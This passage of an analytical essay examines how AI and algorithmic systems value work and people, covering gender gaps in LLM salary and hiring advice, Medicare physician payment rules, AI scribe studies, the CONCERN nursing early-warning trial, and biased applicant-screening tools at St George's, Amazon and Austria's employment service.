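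The second experiment sent 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all recommended more for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues emphasise the shared direction more than the average, which depends on how much weight each model is given.

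The models' other negotiation advice differed between women and men. In the open-ended experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to women. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options or equity and 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

In the second experiment, the models ranked a fixed list of 25 employment terms, so they couldn't leave childcare out of the advice to men. They still gave parental leave, remote work and flexible hours higher priority for women, and equity, relocation help and salary increases higher priority for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. Born and colleagues also had 500 American adults rate how strongly each term suggested a traditional caregiver or breadwinner. The differences in the models' rankings correlated with these ratings at 0.71, in the expected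 direction.

One defence of the models is that women may, on average, want flexibility more than men do. Born and colleagues reply that a candidate who has said nothing about family or preferences shouldn't receive advice based on a group average, even an accurate one. They add that workplaces and expectations about childcare shape those preferences. The reply is persuasive about advice to individuals, because a woman who wants parental leave can ask about it but has no way of knowing that a man with her CV would have heard more about equity.

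The first experiment is much weaker evidence about the worth of care work. Its three occupations are all well-paid professional or managerial jobs. A model's advice to a female consultant to prioritise childcare support implies that childcare is her responsibility. That is a judgement about who should look after children, and it is compatible with paying nursery staff very well.

If Seo and Chung are right that unpaid care lowers the standing of women's work, and candidates follow the models' advice, the advice could indirectly help keep that standing low. Born and colleagues didn't test whether anyone follows it.

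### Choosing whom to interview

Experiments on hiring have less consistent results. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time overall, and every model favoured women. When the models scored one CV at a time, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible.

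This doesn't contradict the salary experiments, because the tasks are different. An employer who used models for both tasks might interview more women and then offer them lower salaries. But it does show that language models don't disadvantage women in every decision about work.

In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi come closer to testing how models rank jobs, because they examined which advertisements the models matched with women. They took 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked six small open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates. About a third of the advertisements gave a salary.

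The raw results depended heavily on how often each model chose the woman, so the researchers also adjusted the choices to give women half of the interviews. They did this by moving the cut-off on the probability that each model assigns to each answer. The table converts their pay gaps from logarithms to percentages.

| Model | How often it chose the woman | Pay in jobs where it chose the woman, compared with the man | The same comparison with an even split |
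| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral | 1% | 22% higher | 57% lower |
| Qwen | 17% | about the same | 13% lower |
| Llama-3.1 | 41% | 4% lower | 9% lower |
| Granite | 61% | 15% lower | 9% lower |
| Llama-3 | 73% | 15% higher | 16% higher |
| Gemma | 87% | 20% lower | 48% lower |

Before the adjustment, three models matched women with lower-paid jobs and two matched them with higher-paid ones. Ministral's 22% means little, because the model rarely chose a woman, and did so mostly when the employer had asked for one. Its choices also depended on the order of the names, and when the researchers swapped "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt, it went from choosing the woman 1% of the time to almost every time. Llama-3.1's choices hardly changed, so the researchers used it for their closer analysis.

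With an even split, five of the six models matched women with lower-paid jobs, and only Llama-3 still matched them with better-paid ones. For Llama-3.1, the gap disappeared when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state. The lower pay came from the kinds of jobs the model matched women with, rather than from it choosing the worst-paid advertisements within an occupation.

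Those matches followed familiar gender patterns. Llama-3.1 chose the woman for 50% of jobs in personal care and service but only 31% in construction. It was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy, and the man when it mentioned supervision or advanced coding.

The experiment shows that Llama-3.1 associates caring skills with women. According to the devaluation thesis, that association is one reason care is badly paid. The models did not put a value on the work, because employers had already set the salaries. A model that sent every woman to a nursing job and every man to a software job would produce a pay gap even if it rated nursing above software.

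### How far findings about women bear on the worth of their work

If a higher share of women in an occupation lowers its later pay, as Levanon, England and Allison found, a hiring model that keeps recommending women for the same occupations would help keep pay there low. The effect depends on how many employers use such models and whether they follow the recommendations. Recommending more women for care work reinforces the existing pattern, but choosing more women in every profession, as the models Rozado tested did, might weaken it.

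Models can also portray more women without changing which jobs they portray as most female or most male. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write stories about characters in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. Yet for every model, the order of occupations from most female to most male followed popular stereotypes more closely than it followed the actual workforce.

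The researchers think post-training probably raised the number of women in the stories. GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy use of such training, made 82% of its characters men, but it is also much older and less capable than the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-4's job ratings showed a similar pattern, in that they were well above the public's but in much the same order. If post-training tends to change average ratings but not rankings, a model could rate care work more highly and still place it below technical work, though the stories about gender aren't enough to infer this.

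Researchers could connect the two questions directly by describing an unfamiliar job to a model, stating in one version that most of the people who do it are women and in another that most are men, and asking what the job should pay. A lower figure for the first version would be devaluation in the strict sense, because the work would be identical. Van der Linden and colleagues found that changing an invented worker's sex rarely changed the salary, which suggests the difference might be small. But those workers had familiar job titles, and the usual pay for a familiar title may already be lower if the job is seen as women's work.

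## Hospital payment data, staff time and AI tools

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, publishes prices for thousands of doctors' services. Private insurers often base their own prices on this list, and many hospitals use it to measure how much work their doctors do. Models trained on American billing data therefore learn from records that contain these prices.

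### How Medicare prices a doctor's work

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives each service a score in relative value units, as CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains. The score has three parts. "Work" covers the time and effort of the professional who bills for the service, "practice expense" covers costs such as staff, equipment and rent, and "malpractice" covers insurance against lawsuits. CMS adjusts the units for local costs and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

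payment = (work + practice expense + malpractice) × conversion factor

For most doctors, the conversion factor in 2026 is $33.40 per unit. An office visit with an established patient, lasting at least 40 minutes, counts as 2.80 units of work. A diagnostic colonoscopy, in which the doctor examines the bowel with a camera, counts as 3.18. The work part of the payment is therefore $93.52 for the visit (2.80 × $33.40) and $106.21 for the colonoscopy (3.18 × $33.40).

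Whether the visit or the colonoscopy pays better per minute depends on how long the colonoscopy takes. At these values, the rates are equal if the doctor spends 40 minutes on the visit and about 45 on the colonoscopy, including preparation and the report. The examination itself often takes less than half an hour, so a doctor who works quickly earns more per hour from colonoscopies than from visits.

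The difference used to be much larger. In *Medicare Payment for Cognitive vs Procedural Care* (2013), Sinsky and Dugdale calculated that Medicare paid three to five times as much per hour for common procedures as for visits spent examining, thinking and talking. At that time the colonoscopy had 3.69 units of work and the long visit 2.11, so the colonoscopy was worth 75% more, compared with 14% more now. CMS made most of that change before AI note-taking was common, by lowering the value of colonoscopies and raising the value of office visits.

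### Who proposes the values

CMS gets most of its work values from a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation. The committee surveys doctors who perform a service about how long it takes and how demanding it is, then recommends a value, which CMS can reject. The committee recommended 7.06 units for an operation to relieve pressure on spinal nerves, for example, but CMS proposed 6.23 for 2027, according to the Society of Interventional Radiology's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (MPFS) Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

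According to the same summary, CMS complains that few doctors answer the surveys, that those who do may not be typical, and that the committee has never surveyed many of the services. A new value can also take several years to reach the price list. Doctors who answer have an interest in a high value for their own specialty, although that doesn't mean they answer dishonestly.

Out-of-date time estimates favour procedures over conversations. Suppose a procedure took an hour when the committee valued it, and better equipment has since cut that to half an hour. Until somebody revises the value, the doctor can do two procedures in an hour and earn twice as much. A 40-minute conversation still takes 40 minutes, so the hourly pay for it does not change.

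Medicare's price for some operations includes follow-up visits in the weeks after surgery. CMS reports that several years of data show these visits are not occurring, so Medicare is paying for time that surgeons didn't spend with patients.

CMS has asked for comments on whether a private organisation should both define the billing codes and recommend their values, which some critics consider a conflict of interest. According to the American Society of Hematology's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, the 2027 proposal is a sign that CMS may move away from the AMA's codes and committee.

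### The efficiency adjustment

For 2026, without waiting for new surveys, CMS cut work values by 2.5% for nearly every service that it doesn't price by time. CMS will make this "efficiency adjustment" every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that CMS calculated the figure by adding up five years of a productivity adjustment from an official index of doctors' costs. CMS reasons that doctors get faster at a procedure as they gain experience and as technology improves.

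The exemptions matter most for how care is valued. Office visits, care management, mental health services and maternity care keep their full values, as do services that CMS prices by time, such as much of physical rehabilitation. *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Finalized*, from the American palliative care organisation CAPC, notes that the exempt codes support most palliative care services.

Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* quotes CMS's reasons, which were the "long-standing overvaluation of certain procedures" and the undervaluation of time-intensive services such as primary care. CMS had judged part of its own ranking of work to be wrong and started to correct it.

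However, the correction is small. The table shows the two services from 2025 to 2027, assuming the colonoscopy's work value stays at 3.18 in 2027. The payments are for the work part only.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion factor | $32.35 | $33.40 | $32.63 |
| Colonoscopy, units of work | 3.26 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Colonoscopy, payment for work | $105.46 | $106.21 | $103.76 |
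| Long visit, units of work | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Long visit, payment for work | $90.58 | $93.52 | $91.36 |

In 2026 the doctor's payment for the work of a colonoscopy rose slightly, because the increase in the conversion factor was larger than the efficiency adjustment. Payment for an office visit rose more, because office visits are exempt from the adjustment. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*, the AMA said the change would reduce payment for more than 7,000 services, or 95% of those that doctors provide. The 95% is presumably a share of the services on the list. It can hardly be a share of the care that patients receive, since office visits are very common.

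The adjustment would also take a long time to catch up with a big improvement in speed. If a procedure now takes 20% less time than its value assumes, and every adjustment is 2.5%, CMS would need nine adjustments to remove the difference, with the ninth in 2050.

Yet the rule supplies a mechanism that Topol's argument from scarcity lacked. An employer might ignore cheaper diagnosis for years, but Medicare now has a standing reason to lower the price of work that technology speeds up, such as reading scans, relative to the price of conversation. If software helps radiologists read faster, future adjustments could reflect that even if no official changes their opinion of radiology. The adjustments would do so only roughly, because CMS applies one national figure to all the affected services, whether or not AI has changed them.

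### What the 2027 rule did

CMS issued its final rule for 2027 on 4 November 2026. The conversion factor for most doctors falls by 2.31%, mainly because a one-year increase of 2.5% expires, as KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) explains. This lowers the price of every service in the same proportion, so their ranking by price stays the same. Other parts of the rule change relative prices, but they don't all favour the same kind of work.

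*Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay and changes same-day and G2211* (Littrell, 2026) describes a change in how Medicare pays extra for complex office visits. Until now doctors could add a flat amount to the bill. From January they can instead raise the price of the visit by 16%, or by 32% if they belong to certain groups that take responsibility for the total cost of their patients' care. A percentage adds more to the price of a long visit than a short one, so the change moves money towards longer visits, although CMS expects little effect on total spending.

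The work part of the payment for the long visit would be $105.98 with the 16% increase, slightly more than the colonoscopy's $103.76, and $120.60 with the 32% increase. Which service has the higher payment for work therefore depends on which visits qualify for an increase.

Another change could reduce payment for talking with patients. When a doctor sees a patient and performs a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay the full price for the more expensive service and 80% for the other, which may be the visit. CMS says it wants to avoid paying twice for work that the procedure's price already covers. The July proposal would have paid 50% for the cheaper service and applied to bigger operations too, but CMS scaled it back after public comments.

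Two new codes pay for clinical staff to provide advance care planning, in which patients discuss the treatment they would want if they became seriously ill. Until now, one pair of codes covered this service. From 2027, doctors may use that pair only for time they spend themselves. The rule also adds payment for group appointments and health coaching, and completes a four-year increase in the value of timed mental health services.

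Medicare's ranking can change. Most of these changes raise the price of talking with patients relative to performing procedures on them. Officials made them after reviewing the prices for reasons largely unconnected with AI, which fits Hatherley's view that a technology alone doesn't change what an institution rewards.

### Where nursing goes in the data

A doctor's bill to Medicare, called a claim, records the patient, the diagnosis, a code for each service, who provided it and what Medicare paid. Hospitals and insurers store millions of claims, and developers use them to train models that predict, for example, which patients will cost the most next year. Because claims include payments, the training data reflect the price list.

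Suppose two patients each take two hours of doctors' time in a year. One has four half-hour procedures at the colonoscopy rate, and the other has three 40-minute visits. In 2026 the payments for work come to $424.84 and $280.56. A model that predicted these payments perfectly would score the first patient about 50% higher. If a hospital used the score to decide who gets extra help, patients who have procedures would move ahead of patients who need long conversations. This might sometimes be right, because procedures can be a sign of serious illness, but the payment amounts come from the price list.

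Nursing is much harder to find in claims than doctors' work. Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based mainly on the diagnosis and treatment, and that amount covers nursing along with the bed and meals. If two patients with the same condition each stay four days, one might need 20 hours of nursing in total and the other 40, but the hospital usually receives the same payment for both.

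Medicare's fixed payments take nursing into account, since hospitals report their nursing costs and those costs influence the amounts. But the amounts reflect averages, so they don't show how much nursing each patient received. A model trained on claims therefore can't learn what an extra hour of nursing is worth, just as a pay formula can't give weight to a skill nobody scored.

In a doctor's office, a nurse's time counts as practice expense, along with supplies and equipment, while "work" refers to the work of the professional who sends the bill. The Society of Interventional Radiology describes a small technical change in the 2027 proposal. For most services, CMS would consider clinical staff's labour as well as the doctor's work when dividing overheads such as rent and billing among services. Nurses' labour would then affect more prices, but CMS would still treat it as a cost of running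 the practice.

Nurse practitioners are an exception. They have advanced training, can diagnose and prescribe, and may bill Medicare themselves, usually at 85% of the doctor's rate. The new codes for advance care planning will also make some staff conversations visible in claims. But practices will bill for these through the supervising doctor, so a researcher would have to look at the code to tell that someone else had the conversation.

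Hospitals' electronic records contain far more about nursing than claims do, because nurses write down measurements, medicines and observations throughout a shift. *Teaching AI, teaching bias* (Dietrich, Czok and Ilskens, 2026), a conceptual paper about public health education, makes the point that classification systems determine which experiences can be measured. The difference between claims and electronic records is an example, since developers who use claims are working with categories chosen to meet accountants' needs.

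### Whether any model has learned the price ranking

*Machine learning and health need better values* (Ghassemi and Mohamed, 2022) argues that health systems often put value for money ahead of other aims, such as patients' trust, and that models trained on the resulting data will make similar judgements. The arithmetic above supports this for a model trained to predict payment. Obermeyer and colleagues also showed that a model trained to predict cost can misjudge patients' needs, but they examined unequal treatment of Black and white patients, not the relative worth of procedures and care.

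No published study appears to show that a model trained on Medicare claims learned to rank procedures above conversation, or doctors' work above nurses'. This is plausible for models that predict spending, but it is an inference from how the data are produced. The inference is weaker for models that predict something else, such as death or infection, because they use claims as inputs and the prices needn't affect their output.

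Medicare's rule changes would allow a fairly clean test of whether prices affect how a model ranks patients. A researcher could price the same patients' care at 2025 and 2027 rates, then train the same type of model on each version. Because the patients' illnesses would be identical, any change in the ranking would come from the prices. The efficiency adjustment alone may be too small to change many patients' positions, so going back to 2013 values might give a clearer answer. To test the effect of counting nursing, the researcher would have to add nursing hours from staffing records and see which patients moved up the ranking.

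### Which tasks AI devices serve

If the people who build and buy medical AI follow the existing ranking of work, the mix of products might reflect that ranking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of authorised medical devices that use AI, and the July 2025 edition contained more than 1,200. About three quarters were in radiology, where most help to produce, measure or interpret scans. About a tenth were in cardiovascular medicine, including software that reads heart tracings. Neurology was third, with far fewer.

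The list would contain more tools for diagnosis than for care even if developers valued the two equally. The FDA sorts devices by the medical panel that leads the review, and it has no nursing panel. The list also covers only regulated products, which are just part of what hospitals use. Much of the software that supports communication or paperwork doesn't legally count as a medical device, so programs that draft clinical notes are generally missing.

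Radiology also has practical advantages for developers. Hospitals have stored scans digitally, in a common file format, for decades. Each scan usually comes with a radiologist's report, which can supply a label. A developer can check whether software found a tumour by comparing its answer with a biopsy, whereas there is no agreed test of how well a nurse comforted a frightened patient. The FDA has already authorised many radiology products, and developers seeking authorisation can often compare a new device with an earlier one.

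At least among medical specialties, the supply of digital images explains the number of AI devices better than pay or esteem does. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, do highly technical and well-paid work, and surgeons are among the best-paid doctors. Yet very few devices on the list are in pathology, and surgery has few compared with radiology. If developers mainly followed pay or esteem, both specialties should have many more. Many pathology laboratories still examined glass slides under a microscope long after radiologists had gone digital.

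That supply depends partly on how hospitals value work. They bought digital scanners and storage partly because insurers pay for each scan. Medicare often pays separately for taking a scan and for interpreting it, so a company selling radiology software can point to a service with a price, unlike a company selling a tool for bedside nursing. But a hospital that receives a fixed payment per stay keeps whatever it saves on staff, which gives it a reason to buy tools for nurses as well. The device list can't show how much each incentive matters.

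### What happened to the time saved on notes

Topol expects doctors to spend the time that AI saves with their patients, while Hatherley expects hospitals to fill it with other work. Note-taking software, often called an AI scribe, offers a more direct test of this disagreement. It records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

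In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at one Californian health system to use one of two AI scribes or work as usual for two months. Doctors using Nabla reduced their time on each note by 9.5% relative to the comparison group. Doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear reduction.

A note took about four and a half minutes at the start, so a 9.5% saving is roughly 25 seconds. The doctors used Nabla in only about 30% of their visits. If all the savings came from those visits, Nabla saved a little under a minute and a half per visit. That is useful over a full day, but it wouldn't change a single visit much.

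In a second randomised trial, Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in stages over 24 weeks. The clinicians' scores for exhaustion and detachment clearly improved, but their sense of professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. Tired doctors probably listen less well, so less exhaustion could help patients even if appointments stay the same length. Neither trial was designed mainly to measure how long doctors spent talking with patients.

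A much larger observational study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity With Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Powered Scribes* (Rotenstein et al., 2026), compared about 1,800 clinicians who started using AI scribes with more than 6,700 who hadn't, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the users spent about 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record. They also saw about half a patient more per week.

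For a clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week, saving 13 minutes per eight hours adds up to about 40 minutes. Half of an extra 30-minute visit takes 15 minutes. On those assumptions, extra visits took up a little over a third of the saved time. The clinicians may have spent the rest with patients, on messages or at home with their families. Clinicians who chose to use the software may also have differed from the others in ways the comparison didn't account for.

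So some of the time went to extra appointments, as Hatherley predicted, but apparently not all of it. The result doesn't show who decided to add the visits. A clinician might have accepted an extra patient because the patient needed to be seen that day.

Billing gives a hospital a reason to use time saved on notes for extra appointments rather than longer conversations. Doctors can choose the billing code for an office visit by its total length, and Medicare counts the time they spend on the note that day. A doctor who writes for two minutes less and talks for two minutes more earns the same, because the total length hasn't changed. If the doctor instead saves a minute and a half on each of 20 visits and uses the half hour to see another patient, the extra 30-minute visit adds 1.92 units of work, for which Medicare pays $64.13 in 2026.

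Holmgren and colleagues found in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* that doctors who adopted AI scribes billed about 1.8 more relative value units a week than would otherwise have been expected, worth roughly $3,000 a year at Medicare's 2025 rate. Such a rise can come from more visits or from fuller notes that justify a higher-paying code. In the second case, the hospital earns more without any change in how doctors spend their time.

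The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat members of the Kaiser Permanente health plan, has different incentives. Members mostly pay in advance, so an extra visit brings in little extra money. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) reports that more than 7,000 of the group's doctors used the software in over 2.5 million visits in its first year. They saved almost 15,800 hours of documentation, or about 22 seconds a visit.

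Tierney's team also surveyed patients. Of those who answered, 47% said their doctor had spent less time looking at the computer, and 39% said the doctor had spent more time speaking directly to them. This is some of the best evidence for Topol's side, and it suggests that the main benefit may be attention. A doctor who no longer has to type can look at the patient throughout the visit, even if it is no longer than before. However, the survey recorded patients' impressions rather than measurements, and those who knew about the new software may have expected an improvement.

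Doctors give similar accounts. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems before and after 30 days with an AI scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also reported less documentation after hours and found it easier to give patients undivided attention. But the study had no comparison group and relied on clinicians' own reports. The randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues, which measured time from computer logs, found savings of well under a minute per note.

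The clinicians in Olson's survey also said they could fit slightly more patients into their schedules if there were an urgent need. A doctor can therefore pay closer attention to each patient and also see more of them, so Topol's hope and Hatherley's worry can both come true in the same clinic.

None of these studies showed whether hospitals began to hire, promote or pay doctors for their skill with patients, which was the larger part of Topol's prediction. Note-taking software is also a limited test of the prediction, because the software takes over typing but leaves diagnosis to the doctor.

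### A model that learns from nurses' concern

CONCERN, an early-warning system for deteriorating hospital patients, is the main counterexample to the claim that medical AI overlooks caring work. It relies on how nurses behave when they are worried, whereas most such systems rely on abnormal measurements, such as falling blood pressure.

An experienced nurse often senses that a patient is deteriorating before the measurements show it. The nurse may check the patient more often than the schedule requires, add a written comment to a reading or hold back a routine medicine. These actions appear in the electronic record, and CONCERN's developers trained a model to find the patterns in them that tend to come before deterioration. The model updates a risk score for each patient, which the whole care team can see as green, yellow or red.

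Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested the system in a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital stays, reported in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems, 37 to use CONCERN and 37 to continue with usual care. Randomising whole units made sense because doctors and nurses on one ward share information, and a warning about one patient could change how they treat the next.

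At any given point in their stay, patients on the CONCERN units had a 35.6% lower risk of death, with a margin of error from about 22% to 47%. Their stays were about a tenth shorter, and their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was 7.5% lower. Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. Together with fewer deaths, the additional transfers suggest that staff recognised danger earlier and moved patients in time, though more transfers might be a bad sign in another context.

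A fall in deaths of this size is remarkable for a warning system, and trials in other hospitals would show whether it holds where nurses keep records differently. Staff on the CONCERN units also necessarily knew they had the system. Still, this is a large randomised trial with patient survival as a main outcome, which is stronger evidence than most medical AI has.

The result counts against a strong version of Hatherley's premise that machine learning reinforces the low ranking of caring skills. Watching patients closely is central to nursing, and here it supplied the information that made a model useful. This was possible because the developers trained CONCERN to predict deterioration from nurses' records. A model trained to predict payments from claims would have had no record of the additional checks.

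The CONCERN trial measured patient outcomes and did not test whether nurses' pay, staffing or authority changed, so it does not show whether the system raised nurses' standing. The system might lead the hospital to act on nurses' judgement more often, because a nurse who has a bad feeling about a patient may struggle to persuade a busy doctor, and a red warning on the doctor's own screen is harder to dismiss.

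Doctors may also come to trust the score more than the nurse, and credit the software with a warning that began when a nurse decided to check on a patient again. Managers might conclude that less experienced nurses are good enough now that a program raises the alarm, although the program depends on nurses who know when to worry. If a hospital told nurses to make extra checks on everyone, or cut staffing until they had no time for any, the pattern of checks would no longer show which patients nurses were worried about.

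When Medicare pays a fixed amount per stay, a hospital gains financially if patients go home sooner. No Medicare rule passes that gain on to the nurses whose observations helped shorten the stays, so they will probably not receive it unless someone decides they should. A follow-up study could compare nurse staffing, pay grades and turnover on units with and without CONCERN, and ask doctors how much weight they give to a nurse's worry when no score is displayed.

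## Systems that select applicants and jobseekers

Topol expects medical schools to start choosing students for empathy. That will be harder if a school leaves the first round of selection to software that copies its earlier choices, as one London school did more than forty years ago.

### A program written to agree with the selectors

In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, explain that he first studied how the school's selectors made these choices. He then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. He wanted to save the staff work, and the school hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

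Franglen worked out the rules himself, so this wasn't machine learning in the modern sense. But he wanted the rules to reproduce the panel's gradings, as a model is trained to reproduce the labels in its data.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave lower scores to women and to people with non-European names, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

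Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but decided not to serve a formal notice on it. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records the government's statement that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had turned down.

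Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected bias already in the system and added none of its own. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when confronted. If so, minority applicants had a better chance with the program than they once had with the panel, though the program still discriminated against them.

Judging by its student body, St George's appeared to have no problem, according to Times Higher Education's *Figure it out*. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Nobody could compare the 12% with the share among applicants, because the form didn't record race. Many of the staff involved in selection didn't know what the program contained, and those who did hadn't reported the bias.

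The program ranked people, but the case is not evidence that it ranked skills, because Lowry and Macpherson don't say how it weighed exam results against signs of kindness or other personal qualities.

### Copying admissions committees today

Newer models calculate the weights automatically. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Decision Support Tool for Residency Applicant Screening and Review* (Burk-Rafel and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for an American residency programme, the hospital training that follows medical school. The data covered 8,243 applicants over three years, of whom human reviewers had invited 1,235 to an interview. The model predicted these invitations from more than 60 features of each application.

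The model scored a randomly chosen invited applicant above a randomly chosen uninvited one about 95% of the time. When the researchers removed scores on the national licensing exam, the figure fell only to 94%. Other features probably carried much of the same information, although the reviewers may also have cared little about the exam. People with high scores tend to have good grades and to come from well-regarded schools, and an applicant's medical school strongly influenced the predictions. A programme that dropped exam scores to give more weight to empathy might therefore still invite much the same people.

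Applicants' descriptions of their own activities seem more likely to show interpersonal qualities. In *A New Tool for Holistic Residency Application Review*, Mahtani and colleagues (2023) predicted interview invitations from the words in 6,403 applicants' descriptions. The words alone scored 80% on the same measure, and adding the rest of the application raised this to 92%. Phrases about leadership, research and work on social justice or health inequalities were associated with invitations. An applicant who campaigns for fairer health care may well be compassionate, but could also be brusque with patients.

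In *Artificial Intelligence Screening of Medical School Applications*, Triola and colleagues (2023) tested a model in live selection. They trained it on 14,555 applications to copy the faculty's decisions to invite, hold or reject. It predicted invitations fairly well in a later year (83%) but was not much better than chance at identifying the "hold" group (62%). In the 2019 admissions cycle, they randomly assigned 1,827 applications to faculty reviewers and 1,873 to the model. Faculty and the model recommended interviews at similar rates, overall and for women and applicants from under-represented groups.

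St George's never made this check. The check shows that the model treated these groups much as the faculty did, which is reassuring only if the faculty treated them fairly.

All three models ranked people. Their results don't show whether committees, or the models that copied them, ranked applicants with high test scores above those with good interpersonal skills, because the researchers had no separate measure of empathy. Schools also judge interpersonal qualities mostly at the interview, after the stage these models copy.

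If a school followed Topol's advice and introduced a test of how applicants respond to a distressed patient, its past records would contain no results for that test, just as some skills go unscored in a pay formula. The school would have to set the test's weight by hand, or let people select students for several years before retraining the model.

In Burk-Rafel and colleagues' study, programme directors used the model in a way that didn't simply repeat past choices. They used it to pick 20 applicants for interview from among those whom human reviewers had screened out. The model served as a second check, and the directors decided when to act on its results.

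### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

From 2014 a team at Amazon built programs to score job applicants' CVs from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew about it. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. These CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

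By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They gave lower scores to CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but had no guarantee that they wouldn't pick up other signs of an applicant's sex. One of Dastin's sources said the models favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

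The models also gave little weight to common technical skills, including the ability to write code, even though the tool was for hiring programmers. The weight on a term depends on how well it separates applicants, and a skill that almost every applicant lists can't do that. The low weight doesn't mean that Amazon considered coding unimportant. Similarly, a model for hiring nurses might give no weight to compassion if every applicant claimed to have it.

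Dastin doesn't say exactly what the models were trained to predict. It may have been whom Amazon hired, how well people performed, or how closely a CV resembled earlier ones. If it was resemblance, the shortage of women among past applicants could have produced the bias even if Amazon's recruiters had treated every woman fairly.

Outsiders couldn't tell how many applicants Amazon's recruiting tool affected. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, that the results were almost random, and that Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Because the tool worked so badly, it is a weak example of a model faithfully preserving an employer's judgement.

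Amazon's tool ranked people, and its weights also ranked the words they used to describe their skills. Each model dealt with a particular type of job, so the reported results don't show how the models would have ranked technical work against care work.

### Care obligations in the Austrian model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a statistical model to estimate each unemployed person's chance of finding work. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists age, sex, nationality, education, health, occupation, career history and care obligations among the model's inputs. The model then assigned people to groups with high, medium or low chances.

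Its label was the number of days similar people had spent in work. This reflected the choices of thousands of employers and of the jobseekers themselves, whereas the panel's gradings at St George's recorded the opinion of the institution using the model.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter published the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). Their example formula subtracts 0.14 from the log-odds of finding work for being a woman and a further 0.15 for having care obligations. The care deduction applied only to women, presumably because the records showed no similar disadvantage for men. By this formula, if a man had a 68% chance of finding work in the next few months, an otherwise identical woman would have a 65% chance, and a woman with care obligations 61%.

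A lower score didn't always mean less help. The high group started at 66%, so both of these women would be in the medium group, where the AMS planned to concentrate its support, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Near the bottom of the scale, a similar deduction could move a woman from the medium group to the low one. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group would still have had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

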